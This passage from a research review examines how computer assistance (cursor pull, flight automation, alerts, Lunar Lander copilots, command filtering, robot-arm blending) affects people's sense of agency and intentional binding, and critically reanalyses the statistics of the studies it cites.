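Several experiments have found less intentional binding when a computer helps, but in few of them the computer corrected people's hand movements. The pointing experiment by Coyle and colleagues, which they describe as the first study of binding in a machine-assisted task, most resembles the robot-arm example.

### A cursor drawn to its target

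Twenty-four people used a mouse to move a cursor from the middle of a screen to one of two green targets. The targets were 35 pixels across and lay 810 pixels to the left and right. People could choose either target, so the computer had to work out which one they wanted before it could help. They could wait as long as they liked before moving, but then had to hit the target as quickly and accurately as possible. Clicking on it caused a beep 150, 400 or 700 ms later. Participants, who believed the delay could be anything from 50 to 950 ms, then estimated its length.

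Each time the mouse moved, the program pulled the cursor towards the nearer target, and the assistance level set how strong the pull could be. At the mild and medium levels, the program helped only while the person was moving the mouse. At the high level, once the cursor had left the start area, it continued to the target even if the hand stopped. Because the targets were directly to the left and right, much of the pull just sped the cursor up in the direction it was already going. By contrast, the software in the robot-arm example changed the direction of the movement but not its speed.

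Each person did 36 trials at each of the four levels, in one block per level. Each participant had a different one of the 24 possible block orders, so practice and tiredness should have affected every level equally.

| Assistance level | Mean error in estimating the delay | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | −16.78 ms | 70.70 ms |
| Mild | −16.32 ms | 82.03 ms |
| Medium | 9.93 ms | 85.92 ms |
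| High | 4.53 ms | 79.54 ms |

Negative errors are underestimates, so lower numbers indicate more binding. Binding was almost the same with mild help as with none, fell from mild to medium help (the only statistically significant change), and did not fall further at the high level. Coyle and colleagues had expected a small fall with each increase in help. They concluded that a computer can help up to a point while people keep a strong sense of agency. They suggest there may be a "tipping point or sweet spot" where help could maximise speed or accuracy with little loss of the experience of agency.

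### How well the numbers support a sweet spot

The test for any difference among the four levels gave p = 0.05, so differences at least this large would occur about one time in twenty if assistance had no effect. The evidence for a difference between mild and medium assistance, taken on its own, is stronger (t = 3.08, p < 0.01). But a sweet spot also requires that mild assistance did not reduce the sense of agency, and a non-significant result shows only that the experiment did not detect a reduction.

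Dividing the published difference between two levels by its t value gives the standard error of that difference. The standard error gives a rough 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well.

| Step | Change in mean error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None to mild | +0.5 ms | −26 to +27 ms |
| Mild to medium | +26.3 ms | +9 to +44 ms |
| Medium to high | −5.4 ms | −32 to +21 ms |

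Mild help may have left binding unchanged, or it may have reduced it by 27 ms, as much as the drop that Coyle and colleagues did detect. A steady drop of 10 ms per level, the kind of pattern they originally expected, also lies within all three intervals, though near the edge of the mild-to-medium interval. The experiment therefore gives fair evidence that binding was lower with medium help than with mild help, but very little about how binding changes across the full range of levels.

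At the high assistance level, the cursor completed its movement automatically, so people had less control over its path than at any other level. Average binding was still slightly stronger than at the medium level, which is odd if binding follows actual control. The interval around the estimate is wide, so this difference could easily be noise.

The averages also do not show that binding was present without help and absent with medium help. The unassisted mean of −16.78 ms has a standard error of about 14 ms, so it is not clearly different from zero. Coyle and colleagues recommend using interval estimation to compare conditions rather than to measure the amount of binding in a single condition.

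Coyle and colleagues report neither speed nor accuracy, which is a more serious problem for the sweet spot. They told participants to be fast and accurate but were interested in the time estimates. Finding a level of help that improves performance and leaves the sense of agency intact requires measuring both. Mild help might have made pointing much faster, or it might have made too little difference to justify any loss of agency. Coyle and colleagues also excluded people who repeatedly missed, including one who missed 18 times at a single assistance level. The others presumably hit the target on most trials with or without help. Because the effect of help on success is unknown, the experiment does not show that help raised success while lowering the sense of agency.

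The experiment also offers a hint about whether participants were aware of the help. After each block, an experimenter asked whether they had noticed any problems, without mentioning help. Their answers strongly indicated that they noticed a difference between the unassisted block and each assisted block, including the one with mild help. If mild help left binding unchanged, noticing the help was not enough to reduce binding. This would count against a simple version of apparent mental causation, in which a visible rival cause weakens the sense of agency. However, nobody asked participants how much control they felt, so their judgement of agency could have fallen in the mild condition without showing in the data.

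Coyle (2013), in *Replicating and Applying a Neuro-Cognitive Experimental Technique in HCI Research*, called the possibility of a sweet spot "very intriguing" and said it needed further investigation and replication before anyone could generalise it.

Another experiment by Kumar and Srinivasan took success into account. As Limerick and colleagues describe it, people aimed at targets with a joystick that gave them low, medium or full control, then pressed a trigger that made a blue circle appear. Binding fell as automation increased when they missed the target, but not when they hit it. That fits the idea that reaching a goal can make up for lost control over the movement. It is hard to reconcile with Coyle and colleagues' result, since their participants presumably hit most targets and binding still fell. Sorting trials by outcome is also risky, because people do not miss at random. A miss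 with full control usually means that the person aimed badly, while a miss with low control might be caused by the machine, and the two may feel different for reasons unrelated to the amount of help.

### Automating a decision

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, found a more orderly decline in a flight task. Their 13 participants worked at a French aerospace laboratory but had no particular expertise in controlling aircraft. They watched their plane follow a route on a screen until another aircraft appeared in its way, which the computer always marked with a red circle. Avoiding it meant choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to carry it out. Berberian and colleagues automated these steps one after another.

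| Automation level | Chooses the heading | Sets the heading | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | Computer | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and setting | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

A message saying whether the conflict was resolved appeared 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms after the button press, and participants estimated this delay on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. Each person did nine trials at each level. After each block, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

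With each increase in automation, participants judged the delay to be longer (p < 0.01 for each comparison), which means less binding, and gave lower ratings of having caused the manoeuvre. Berberian and colleagues also correlated each participant's time estimates with their ratings across the four levels. The average correlation was −0.84, so people tended to give longer estimates at the levels where they felt less responsible for the manoeuvre.

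Dewey and Knoblich's correlations were near zero, but they compared people with one another rather than following each person from level to level. A correlation based on four points is easy to inflate, because any two quantities that change steadily in one direction will correlate strongly, even if they have different causes. The figure shows that binding and ratings both responded to automation in the same people, but not that they measure the same experience.

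Full automation is the least informative level. Participants pressed nothing, so they timed the interval from a green light and a sound to the message. Their estimates may differ from those for an interval that starts with a button press for reasons unrelated to agency. The other three levels are easier to compare fairly because participants pressed the same button and timed the same interval in each. Estimates still grew longer as the computer took over the earlier steps. Berberian and colleagues infer that choosing and planning an action contribute to the sense of agency, in addition to any contribution from comparing the expected result with the actual one.

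The effect of automation was clear at delays of 1,500 and 2,250 ms but not significant at 750 ms. This is surprising because binding faded at longer delays in Haggard and colleagues' experiment. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding occurs within a window of time that depends on the task, much as rats learn to avoid a food when illness follows it after a natural delay for digestion. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, so it needs a separate test. The drift of remembered intervals towards their average does not explain the pattern well, because it should leave estimates of the middle delay roughly unchanged, and automation affected those estimates.

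The flight task provides limited evidence about corrected input because automating a decision differs from correcting a movement. At the second level, the computer might propose turning 30° to the right. The participant dials in 30° and presses the button, and the plane turns exactly as commanded. With a corrected joystick, the man with the tremor chooses the cup and the direction himself, but the machine makes the arm move somewhat differently from how he steered it.

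At the second level of the flight task, binding fell even though command and result matched. The comparator model does not obviously explain this drop, which presumably occurred because participants had not chosen the heading. The finding therefore provides little evidence on whether a mismatch between command and movement reduces the sense of agency. It applies more directly to systems that choose the goal for the user, such as a robot arm that decides which of two cups to fetch.

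Berberian and colleagues do not report how often participants resolved the conflict, and they left the relation between agency and performance for later research. *Swarm UIs* (Jobert, Korghlou and colleagues, 2026), a later study that Berberian worked on, used a finer scale of assistance, comparing nine levels of help in interfaces made up of many coordinated modules. More help reduced the sense of agency, and task difficulty did not change this effect. If success made up for lost control, one might expect help to reduce agency less when the task is hard, since people then have more to gain from it.

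### Prompts, workload and long delays

The flight task removed several steps at once from a complicated activity, whereas Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021), in *Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction*, looked at who starts a single event. They tested 180 people online, each in one of three conditions. In the first, participants pressed a key whenever they liked and heard a tone 1,250 to 2,250 ms later. In the intermediate condition, the computer alerted them to press the key, but they could still choose when to do so. In the third, the computer triggered the tone. Participants then reproduced the delay by pressing the space bar twice.

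Their reproductions were on average 28.67 ms too short when they acted freely, 30.92 ms too long when the computer alerted them, and 83.79 ms too long when the computer acted alone. An alert was therefore enough to reduce binding, even though the person still pressed the key and nothing altered the effect of the press.

Zanatto and colleagues also had people remember either two or eight letters during each trial. The higher workload had an effect only in the alert condition, where it raised the average error from 1.80 ms to 60.55 ms. In *Human-machine sense of agency* (2021), the same researchers used shorter delays, from 500 to 1,500 ms, and found that binding was strongest when automation and workload were both low.

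Workload matters because assistance usually makes a task easier. If a high workload reduces binding, assistance that lowers the workload should increase binding, which would partly hide any loss of agency. In the flight task, participants had the most to do under full operator control but also showed the most binding there, so this effect of workload would not explain the result. However, the flight task is only loosely comparable to remembering letters, because people remember letters while they time the interval but finish choosing a heading before it begins.

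In the alert condition with a low workload, binding appeared only when the tone came more than 1,750 ms after the key press. Zanatto and colleagues suggest that people attribute an earlier tone to the computer's alert and a later one to their own action. This explanation is hard to follow because the alert always comes before the key press, so the tone is always closer in time to the press. The researchers also advise designers to give instructions about 2 seconds before the user has to act, but the experiment does not support this advice because it varied the delay between the key press and the tone, not the time between the alert and the press.

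The alert was also a limited form of help. The task had no target to hit and no way to fail, so the alert did not make it easier or improve the outcome. The experiment shows that binding depends on how an action starts, so care is needed with any assisted device that also signals when to act.

### When a computer carries out an instruction

At the far end of the scale, the person gives an instruction and the computer does everything else. Didion and colleagues studied this in two online experiments, adapting a task that Pfister and others designed for pairs of people in *Action and perception in social contexts*. In the original task, a leader pressed a key to produce a tone, and a follower responded to the tone by pressing another key, which in one experiment caused a second tone. Leaders judged the interval between their own key press and the first tone to be shorter than followers did,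 and likewise the interval between that tone and the follower's response.

Didion and colleagues replaced the follower with a computer that spoke in a synthetic voice. In their first experiment, with 35 people in the analysis, a key press caused a beep. The computer then said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square moved that way. In half the trials, participants gave a specific instruction by pressing an arrow key. In the rest, they pressed the space bar, and the computer picked a direction at random. People underestimated the interval between the key press and the beep and overestimated the one between the voice and the movement. Their errors for the interval between the beep and the voice were close to zero. Giving a specific instruction made no difference.

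The second experiment, with 47 people in the analysis, used a simple game in which a ghost moved left or right to win or lose 10 points. There was no beep this time, so the voice responded directly to the key press. Errors averaged −41.90 ms for the interval between the key press and the voice, which Didion and colleagues count as binding. They averaged 30.62 ms for the interval between the voice and the ghost's movement, not significantly different from zero (p = 0.059). A specific instruction again did not affect the estimates.

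Participants' ratings showed a different pattern. After every 18 trials, they rated from 0 to 4 how far they felt they had caused the character to move. They mostly gave high ratings when they had chosen the direction with an arrow key and won points. Ratings were mostly low when they had pressed the space bar, whether the resulting random move won or lost points, so a good outcome alone did not make people feel responsible. Participants almost never chose to lose points, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have felt equally responsible for a bad outcome they had chosen.

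Didion and colleagues conclude that people felt agency over the computer's first response but not over the final outcome, although they judged that they had caused the outcome when their instruction was specific. The ratings clearly support the conclusion about judgement. They followed the difference in actual control between an arrow key, which fully determined the ghost's direction, and the space bar, which had no influence on it. In both conditions the ghost moved only because the person had pressed a key, so people were evidently rating their control over its direction rather than whether they had set it moving.

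The evidence on the feeling of agency is weaker. Participants estimated the time from the computer's voice to the final movement, both events outside their body, but never the time from their own key press to that movement. An interval that starts with one's own key press may seem shorter than an interval between two external events for several reasons. The pairs in the original task offered a better comparison because leader and follower judged the same interval.

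The analysis also makes the zero point hard to interpret. Didion and colleagues first used regression to remove the effect of an interval's length on people's errors, then tested the residuals. Residuals average zero over the whole data set, so if those for one interval are below zero, those for another must be above it. The researchers note that the raw errors showed a similar pattern, so the difference between the intervals is real. But a residual of zero doesn't show that people timed the voice and the movement as accurately as they would have timed two events that they had no connection to.

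When designers want users to take responsibility for what a computer does on their instructions, Didion and colleagues recommend that the system encourage users to stop and reflect. This makes sense if people judge their responsibility only when something prompts them to, as the rating question did. The experiments do not show whether participants would have reached the same judgement without being asked. Input correction also alters specific instructions, which the computer in these experiments never did.

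### From single events to continuous steering

These experiments automate different tasks, but in nearly all of them people judged a short interval between two separate events. The interval usually began with a click or key press that the computer carried out unchanged, and ended with a tone, a message or a single movement. Even in Coyle and colleagues' experiment, the computer had finished correcting the cursor's movement by the time the interval began. If medium help reduced binding, then help with moving the cursor affected how people experienced the click that followed. A reduced sense of agency might have carried over from the movement to the click, or people might have attended differently when they clicked because reaching the target was easier. Their data do not separate these explanations.

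Suppose the man with the tremor steers the arm for four seconds while the software makes small corrections throughout, and a tone sounds when the gripper touches the cup. His estimate of the delay before the tone is a single measurement for the whole reach. It could be the same if the software had made no corrections for three seconds and then swung the arm sharply sideways, although he might experience these two kinds of help differently. Adding tones during the reach would give more measurements, but it would also interrupt the movement and divide his attention.

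Limerick and colleagues accept that binding may be less useful for tasks in which many small actions add up to a longer goal, such as robotic surgery. They suggest that other measures, both direct and indirect, may suit these tasks better.

The designs also leave out errors by the system. Coyle and colleagues deliberately made it very unlikely that the computer would misread which target a person wanted. They propose studying what happens when the computer does misread the target, including how long people take to recover their sense of agency. An assisted arm would regularly make such errors, such as predicting the wrong cup, and people might become wary of its help even when it is right.

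In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) measured binding while participants guided a cursor to a virtual button, either alone or with a computer that also pulled on their hand. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants' average agency rating was 2.57 alone and −2.24 with the computer, but their estimates of the delay after the button press were similar, averaging about 495 ms alone and 488 ms with the computer. Woolford and Suzuki think that binding depends on how well people can predict the moment of the press, which the computer's smooth movements made easy. If they are right, accurate correction could leave binding intact even when people feel that they have lost control.

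Assistance can also raise ratings of control when people steer continuously. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021), people followed a moving target with a joystick. Their rated control rose with assistance and began to fall only when automation exceeded 90%.

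## Screen tasks in which correction raises or lowers reported control

People may report more control simply because a task is going well. Metcalfe and Greene (2007), as described by Wen and colleagues, tested this with a computer game. Players used a mouse to slide a box sideways, catching Xs and avoiding Os as they scrolled down the screen. The experimenters varied the scrolling speed, the density of the targets, and the "turbulence" that disturbed the link between mouse and box. In a "magic" condition, the game counted a hit when the box merely came near an X. Players reported more control when they performed better, even when lenient scoring had improved their results and they knew the improvement came largely from outside help.

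The magic rule changed only the scoring, not the players' commands. Its effect shows that success can raise reported control, but not what happens when a system produces the success by overriding people's commands. In the rest of the game, as Wen and colleagues point out, better performance always coincided with less turbulence, so either could have raised the ratings.

### Steering a dot while the computer ignores some commands

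Wen and colleagues' dot-steering task separates performance from responsiveness. In half of the 60 trials, the computer helped the 17 students by ignoring wrong key presses, which improves performance but makes the dot less responsive. The dot responded to key presses after 100, 400 or 700 ms. After each trial, the students rated from 1 to 9 how far they felt the dot was under their control. They knew that it would sometimes respond late or be out of their control, but not that the computer would help.

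| Delay | Commands ignored in assisted trials | Effect of help on performance | Effect of help on felt control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 31.5% | No significant change | No significant change |
| 400 ms | 43.5% | Faster, with fewer key presses | Higher |
| 700 ms | 50.4% | Faster, with fewer key presses | Higher |

At the two longer delays, students reported more control when the computer ignored about half of their commands than when it carried out all of them. Only one student noticed that the dot did not respond to many commands while it was heading for the square.

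The increase was fairly small. Wen and colleagues correlated each student's ratings with the conditions of the trials, and the average correlation was 0.14 for help, −0.38 for delay and −0.52 for the time taken to reach the square. Squaring the first two suggests that help accounted for about 2% of the variation in a typical student's ratings and delay for about 14%. They also write that all the students reported more control with help. That fits poorly with their correlations for help, which had a standard deviation of 0.19, so a few were probably negative.

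Many of the ignored commands may have been mistakes, which could explain why the students did not miss them. Someone who presses the right key and sees nothing happen for 700 ms is likely to press it again, and the extra presses turn the dot too far. If the computer ignores some of these presses, the dot follows the keys less closely but stays nearer to the course the student wanted. Software that removes a tremor does something similar. The comparator model could then explain the higher ratings too, as long as people predict that the dot will head for the square rather than predicting the effect of each press.

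Wen and colleagues estimate that the help reduced actual control by about 42%, the average share of commands ignored. But that share doesn't measure control over any particular outcome. Once the dot was heading roughly towards the square, students could hardly steer it away, but those who wanted to reach the square got there sooner.

Wen and colleagues explain the difference between short and long delays by cue integration, with performance counting for more when the dot responds late. The results at 100 ms support this less well than they seem to. Help did not significantly improve performance at that delay, so better performance could not have raised the ratings. The computer ignored 31.5% of commands, so students who relied on the match between key presses and movement should have reported less control with help. But their average ratings with and without help were almost identical (p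 = 0.997). Perhaps the ignored presses were such small corrections that nobody noticed they had no effect, but that would mean the match cue was not very sensitive even under good conditions.

### Separating performance from responsiveness

Wen and colleagues also used a path analysis to estimate how much of each effect came from changes in performance. The method assumes an order of causes, here that help and delay affect performance, which affects felt control. It estimates the strength of each link, then multiplies the strengths along an indirect route to get the strength of that route. In the table, a value of 0.13 means that when the cause rises by one standard deviation, felt control rises by 0.13 standard deviations.

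| Cause | Direct effect on felt control | Effect through performance |
|---|---|---|
| Help | 0.00 | +0.13 |
| Delay | −0.25 | −0.11 |

According to these estimates, help raised felt control entirely by improving performance, and ignoring commands did not separately lower it. Delay lowered felt control both directly and by worsening performance. With help and a 400 ms delay, students performed at least about as well as they did without help at 100 ms, but they reported less control, which supports the direct effect of delay.

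The model behind the table has a separate link for every relationship the data could show, so it was certain to fit perfectly whatever the data from this experiment. A larger model, which treated time and key presses as separate measures of performance, fitted very badly. One index of fit was 0.43 and should have been at least 0.90, and another was 0.69 and should have been at most 0.08.

Wen and colleagues conclude that performance mattered more than the match between action and feedback, but the differences between the indirect and direct effects are too small to rank the two. In the larger model, the indirect effects add up to 0.28 and the direct ones to 0.26, ignoring their signs. In the simpler model, the totals are 0.24 and 0.25, which reverses the order.

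The analysis also can't show that better performance caused the higher ratings, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. A student who concentrated well on one trial might have steered better and felt more in control. But the finding that help made students feel more in control at the longer delays does not depend on the path analysis, because the computer assisted on randomly selected trials.

### Telling people about the help

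Under the theory of apparent mental causation, announced help should raise felt control less than hidden help. Inoue, Takeda and Kimura (2017) told participants about the assistance, and felt control still rose with it, according to Ueda and colleagues and to Nakashima and Kumada (2022) in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*. Knowing about this rival cause evidently did not cancel the effect of better performance, but it might have weakened it. Testing this would require comparing informed and uninformed people on the same task.

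In an experiment by Nakashima and Kumada, people who knew that a system often acted for them still reported some control over the result. Twenty-four people watched a black circle slide across the screen and pressed a key once to brake it, trying to stop it inside a square. They knew that in some trials the circle would stop near the square whatever they did, but nobody told them which ones. These automatic trials made up 90 of the 105 in each block. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants rated their control over stopping the circle at between 5.5 and 6.1 on average in the automatic trials, and at 6.8 to 6.9 when their key press applied the brake.

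In the automatic trials, the key press did nothing, but people had pressed at about the right moment. If their presses had worked, the circle would on average have stopped within 16 pixels of the square's centre, although individual attempts varied a lot. People meant the circle to stop near the square, and it did, so on any given trial they had little reason to suspect that the system had stopped it. This may explain why the rating was as high as about 6.

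Nakashima and Kumada also made the circle flash white in half of the automatic trials. When the flash came in response to the key press, average ratings rose from 5.82 to 6.08. When it came at random, ratings fell from 5.91 to 5.54. The flash played no part in braking, and the circle stopped equally close to the square with or without it. An assisted device might therefore seem more controllable if it visibly responds to each command, even if the response doesn't affect the result. The rise was only about a quarter of a point, however, and it disappeared when people controlled the brake themselves.

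In the trials where the brake worked, people stopped the circle less accurately than the system did, yet they reported more control. Their average errors were 152 and 169 pixels in the two blocks, compared with about 125 pixels for the system. In these trials, felt control followed actual control rather than performance. The brake responded after 100 ms, the same delay at which performance made no difference in Wen and colleagues' task. Nakashima and Kumada included these trials mainly to keep people pressing the key and did not test the difference statistically.

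### Increasing the assistance level in steps

Wen and colleagues compared help with no help, whereas Ueda and colleagues varied the amount. Their participants used a joystick to keep a thin cursor on the centre of a wide bar, which moved unpredictably from side to side and kept changing its width. The computer reduced the cursor's distance from the centre by a fixed percentage, the assistance level. Written with a for that level as a fraction, the rule is:

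cursor position = centre + (1 − a) × (joystick position − centre)

"Joystick position" means where the joystick alone would have put the cursor. The blending rule is the same as for the robot arm, but applied to positions rather than directions. At negative levels, the computer increased the error.

Thirty people took part in each of two experiments. The first used assistance levels from −66% to 66% and the second from 80% to 95%, and both included unaided control and full automation. After each trial, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much control they had over the cursor and how well they had performed. Nobody told them about the assistance.

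| Assistance level | Cursor error if the joystick is 100 pixels off | Felt control compared with no assistance |
|---|---|---|
| −66% | 166 pixels | Lower |
| −33% | 133 pixels | No significant difference |
| 33% | 67 pixels | Higher |
| 66% | 34 pixels | No significant difference |
| 80% | 20 pixels | No significant difference |
| 85% | 15 pixels | No significant difference |
| 90% | 10 pixels | No significant difference |
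| 95% | 5 pixels | Lower |
| 100% | 0 pixels | Lower in both experiments |

In their abstract, Ueda and colleagues write that increasing automation enhanced the sense of agency, which began to decline above 90%. Their tests support a weaker claim. Compared with no assistance, felt control was significantly higher only at 33% automation, not clearly different between 66% and 90%, and lower at 95% and 100%. They also describe the ratings as starting to fall before the 80% level, so the change above 90% was a drop below the unassisted level rather than the start of the decline.

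At 66% assistance, the average rating was higher than without assistance, but the difference was no longer significant after Ueda and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons (t = 2.16; p ≈ 0.04 before correction, 0.16 after). The results from 80% upwards come from a different group of people, and nobody tested levels between 33% and 66%. Felt control might therefore peak at 33%, at 50% or somewhat higher.

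Performance ratings, by contrast, were higher at every positive level of assistance than without it, and generally kept rising as assistance increased. At 95% and 100%, people thought they tracked better than they did unaided but felt less in control. At full automation, the cursor tracked the bar perfectly and the joystick had no effect. Participants' ratings of control in this condition did not differ significantly from those at −66%, where the cursor followed the joystick but exaggerated every error.

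The sharp fall near the top of the scale may have occurred because people who tested the joystick with a small movement would barely have seen a response. A movement that would shift an unaided cursor by 100 pixels shifted the assisted one by 10 pixels at 90% assistance and by 5 pixels, the width of the cursor, at 95%.

Ueda and colleagues prefer an explanation based on cue integration. Participants never saw where the joystick alone would have put the cursor. In their account, participants could not easily tell that the computer had moved the cursor at low levels of assistance, so they relied on their performance instead. At high levels, the gap between the expected and visible positions became too obvious to ignore. In a follow-up analysis of the second experiment, larger gaps were associated with lower felt control. But raising the assistance level both widens the gap and makes the cursor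 less responsive, so the analysis does not show which of these changes participants noticed.

Based on this explanation, Ueda and colleagues expect people to tolerate more than 90% assistance on something like a tanker, which responds so slowly that its crew can't easily predict the result of a command. An experiment could test this by adding a delay to the joystick and checking whether it then takes more assistance for felt control to fall below its unaided level. If the visible response matters most, a delay should not raise that threshold much, because the cursor still hardly moves.

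Ueda and colleagues added no delay, yet participants felt more in control at 33%. Good performance can therefore raise ratings when a device responds promptly. Wen and colleagues' results at 100 ms could not show this. The two tasks differ enough that the size of the delay may not explain the different results. An unpredictably moving target could also make it hard to judge how well the cursor follows one's hand.

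Two features of the procedure probably helped people feel in control at high assistance levels. The cursor disappeared if they stopped moving it for more than a second, so they were always using the joystick while it moved. It was also invisible for the first five seconds of each trial, so people never saw it start moving before they touched the joystick. With a real device, users might see it move on its own, and their sense of control could then fall at a lower assistance level.

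### Landing a simulated spacecraft

The people in these experiments could do the task reasonably well without help, but the video game Lunar Lander is much harder. The player fires thrusters to land a small spacecraft between two flags, and beginners usually crash. Engineers who use the game to test shared control call the player the pilot and the correcting software the copilot. In the three studies described here, the copilot did not know where the pilot was supposed to land.

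*To the Noise and Back* (Yoneda, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a copilot that adds random noise to the player's command, then removes the noise with a neural network trained on commands from successful flights. The corrected command is closer to what an expert might do but keeps some of what the player intended. Adding more noise makes the correction stronger.

In *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of copilot but let it intervene less often. Their system, interventional diffusion assistance (IDA), estimates how well the player's command and the copilot's would work for each possible landing place. It executes the copilot's command only if that command is better for every landing place. Otherwise, the player's command goes through unchanged.

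| Study and task | People | Success without help | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| McMahan and colleagues: landing, constant correction | 8 | 14.0% | 68.2% |
| McMahan and colleagues: landing, IDA | 8 | 14.0% | 91.7% |
| Yoneda and colleagues: landing | 17 | 1.8% | 32.4% |
| Yoneda and colleagues: flying to a floating target | 17 | 17.1% | 34.7% |
| Yoneda and colleagues: placing a disk with a robot arm | 14 | 89% | 100% |

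McMahan and colleagues asked players how in control they had felt and how much they believed their inputs had affected the spacecraft's path. Players rated IDA higher than the constant copilot on both questions, and about the same as flying alone on the second. So on the second question, the "greater autonomy" with IDA mentioned in the abstract is true only in comparison with the constant copilot.

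The constant copilot raised success from 14% to 68%, but players felt that their inputs had less effect than under IDA. So they apparently also felt that their inputs had less effect than when they flew alone, even though they usually crashed alone. They could probably see the copilot working against them. With the copilot, time ran out before the spacecraft landed in about 14% of attempts, and it landed outside the flags in another 14%. Both outcomes were very rare without help. The sample is small, although each person played 270 games and did not know which system was active.

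Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, trained a copilot to make the smallest corrections that would keep a simulated spacecraft from crashing. Sixteen people compared it with a placebo that passed on their commands unchanged, without knowing which was which. With the real copilot, they landed successfully about 90% of the time. Schaff and Walter did not ask about felt control, but players rated the real copilot as more responsive than the placebo, even though the real one altered their commands.

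Players also rated the real copilot as more consistent than the placebo, even though the placebo did the same thing every time. Schaff and Walter suggest that people were unfamiliar with how the spacecraft moved. If so, players may have based both ratings on how manageable the spacecraft seemed rather than on how faithfully the software carried out commands.

In such a difficult game, players who report more control with a copilot could be right. A player who flies alone has every command carried out, but the spacecraft nearly always crashes, so the commands have little influence on where it lands. A copilot that keeps the spacecraft upright gives the player more control over where it lands, though less over the thrusters.

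Other tasks suggest that help improves these ratings less when people need it less or when it gets in their way. In Yoneda and colleagues' landing and flying games, participants rated the copilot higher on all five qualities, including responsiveness. In the robot-arm task, where participants already succeeded 89% of the time, every rating except responsiveness improved. Yoneda and colleagues think the copilot's strong correction of movements away from the goal made users feel that it did not respect their actions. In Schaff and Walter's drone task, people found the copilot more helpful and trustworthy than the placebo, but the reported improvements do not include responsiveness. Many participants remarked that the copilot often overrode their commands in order to steady the drone, which made them run out of time.

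### Help that is sometimes wrong

In Wen and Ueda's experiments, the computer had access to the goal and its help was never mistaken. In *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023) varied how often a system was right. They measured intentional binding rather than reported control because they worried that ratings of control might influence people's later ratings of the system.

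Participants judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right and pressed an arrow key to avoid it. In half of the trials they chose the key themselves, and in the rest they had to press the one the system had chosen. In half of the trials, the screen also showed the system's confidence in each direction. A sound followed the key press, and participants estimated the delay as 250, 750 or 1,250 ms before learning whether the choice had been correct.

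The 34 people in the analysis underestimated the delay by 159 ms on average with the least reliable system, 146 ms with the middle one and 127 ms with the most reliable one. Binding was therefore strongest with the system that made the most mistakes. The effect of reliability appeared only when the system displayed its confidence. Yet people were more satisfied with the most reliable system, rating it 74 out of 100 against 39 for the least reliable one, and made more correct choices with it.

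Vantrepotte and colleagues suggest that people put more effort into a task when they can't trust the help, and that binding reflects this effort. Zanatto and colleagues found less binding under a high workload, which is hard to reconcile with that idea unless voluntary effort affects binding differently from effort a task demands. In Vantrepotte and colleagues' experiment, when the system did not show its confidence, binding was also stronger if people had to follow its choice (156 ms) than if they chose for themselves (121 ms). That is roughly the opposite of Berberian and colleagues' result in the flight task. Because binding changed in such unexpected ways, the experiment is weak evidence that unreliable help increases the sense of agency.

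The task also involved no correction of movement. The system chose a key, the person pressed it, and the press had its normal effect. When someone steers a robot arm towards one cup and the software pulls it towards another, however, the error occurs during their own movement, and they can try to resist it. The experiment still shows that people can be most satisfied with a system under which binding is weakest, so designers shouldn't assume that satisfaction and binding rise together.

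### Aiming somewhere else

In all of these tasks, the experimenters chose the goal. Participants had no reason to steer the dot away from the square, let the cursor drift off the bar or land outside the flags. Losing the ability to do so did not hinder them, and they may never have noticed. Wen and colleagues' program would have frustrated anyone who wanted to move the dot past the square to another corner, because it ignored the key presses they needed.

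The Lunar Lander copilots come closer to real use because they had to leave the choice of landing place to the player. Yoneda and colleagues tested different levels of correction with a simulated pilot whose commands were sometimes random. Its success rate was 21% without help, 68% with moderate correction, and 29% with full correction, which ignored the pilot's commands and therefore its choice of landing place. Under full correction the spacecraft crashed less often than without help, but it tended to land in the wrong place. People would presumably notice this and report less control, since they would be aiming at flags that the copilot did not know about. But even in the experiments with people, the game placed the flags, so players could not change their minds during the descent.

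Most participants also did not know whether or when the software was helping. The owner of an assisted device usually knows, and has weeks to learn what it will not do. Inoue and colleagues' result suggests that knowing about the help does not by itself remove the benefit of better performance, but their participants were told about help towards a goal they were already trying to reach.

People also gave their ratings after seeing how each attempt ended. *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe, 2018) found that when people moved a dot past obstacles to a target, telling them afterwards whether they had succeeded changed their sense of agency over the movement.

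In *Metacognition of agency*, Metcalfe, Eich and Miele (2013) varied the result independently of the movement, though without assisting the player's input. They added turbulence to the mouse in some conditions and separately varied how often the targets players touched exploded (every time or 75% of the time). A version with input correction could vary the level of assistance instead of the turbulence. It could also let people choose between two targets and occasionally signal them to switch after they had started moving. Software already correcting toward the first target would then work against the switch, and their control ratings would show whether people who felt fully in control a moment earlier still did.

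## Robot arms, guiding forces and assistance applied to the body

Moderate help could increase people's sense of control in the dot-steering and cursor-tracking tasks. But when Collier and colleagues combined people's joystick commands with a system's commands to steer a real robot arm, more help only reduced their sense of control.

### A robot arm at five assistance levels

Twenty-four people used a joystick to guide the arm's gripper to a small can of tomato paste. Pushing the joystick moved the gripper forwards, backwards or sideways, and twisting it moved the gripper up or down. They did this in five pairs of trials. The second trial of each pair used an assistance level (α) of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the first used a level that differed from it by up to 0.4. Nobody told participants the levels. After each pair, they said which trial had involved more help. They then rated the second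 trial from 1 to 5 on four statements, such as that they felt they were controlling the arm's movement, or that it obeyed their will.

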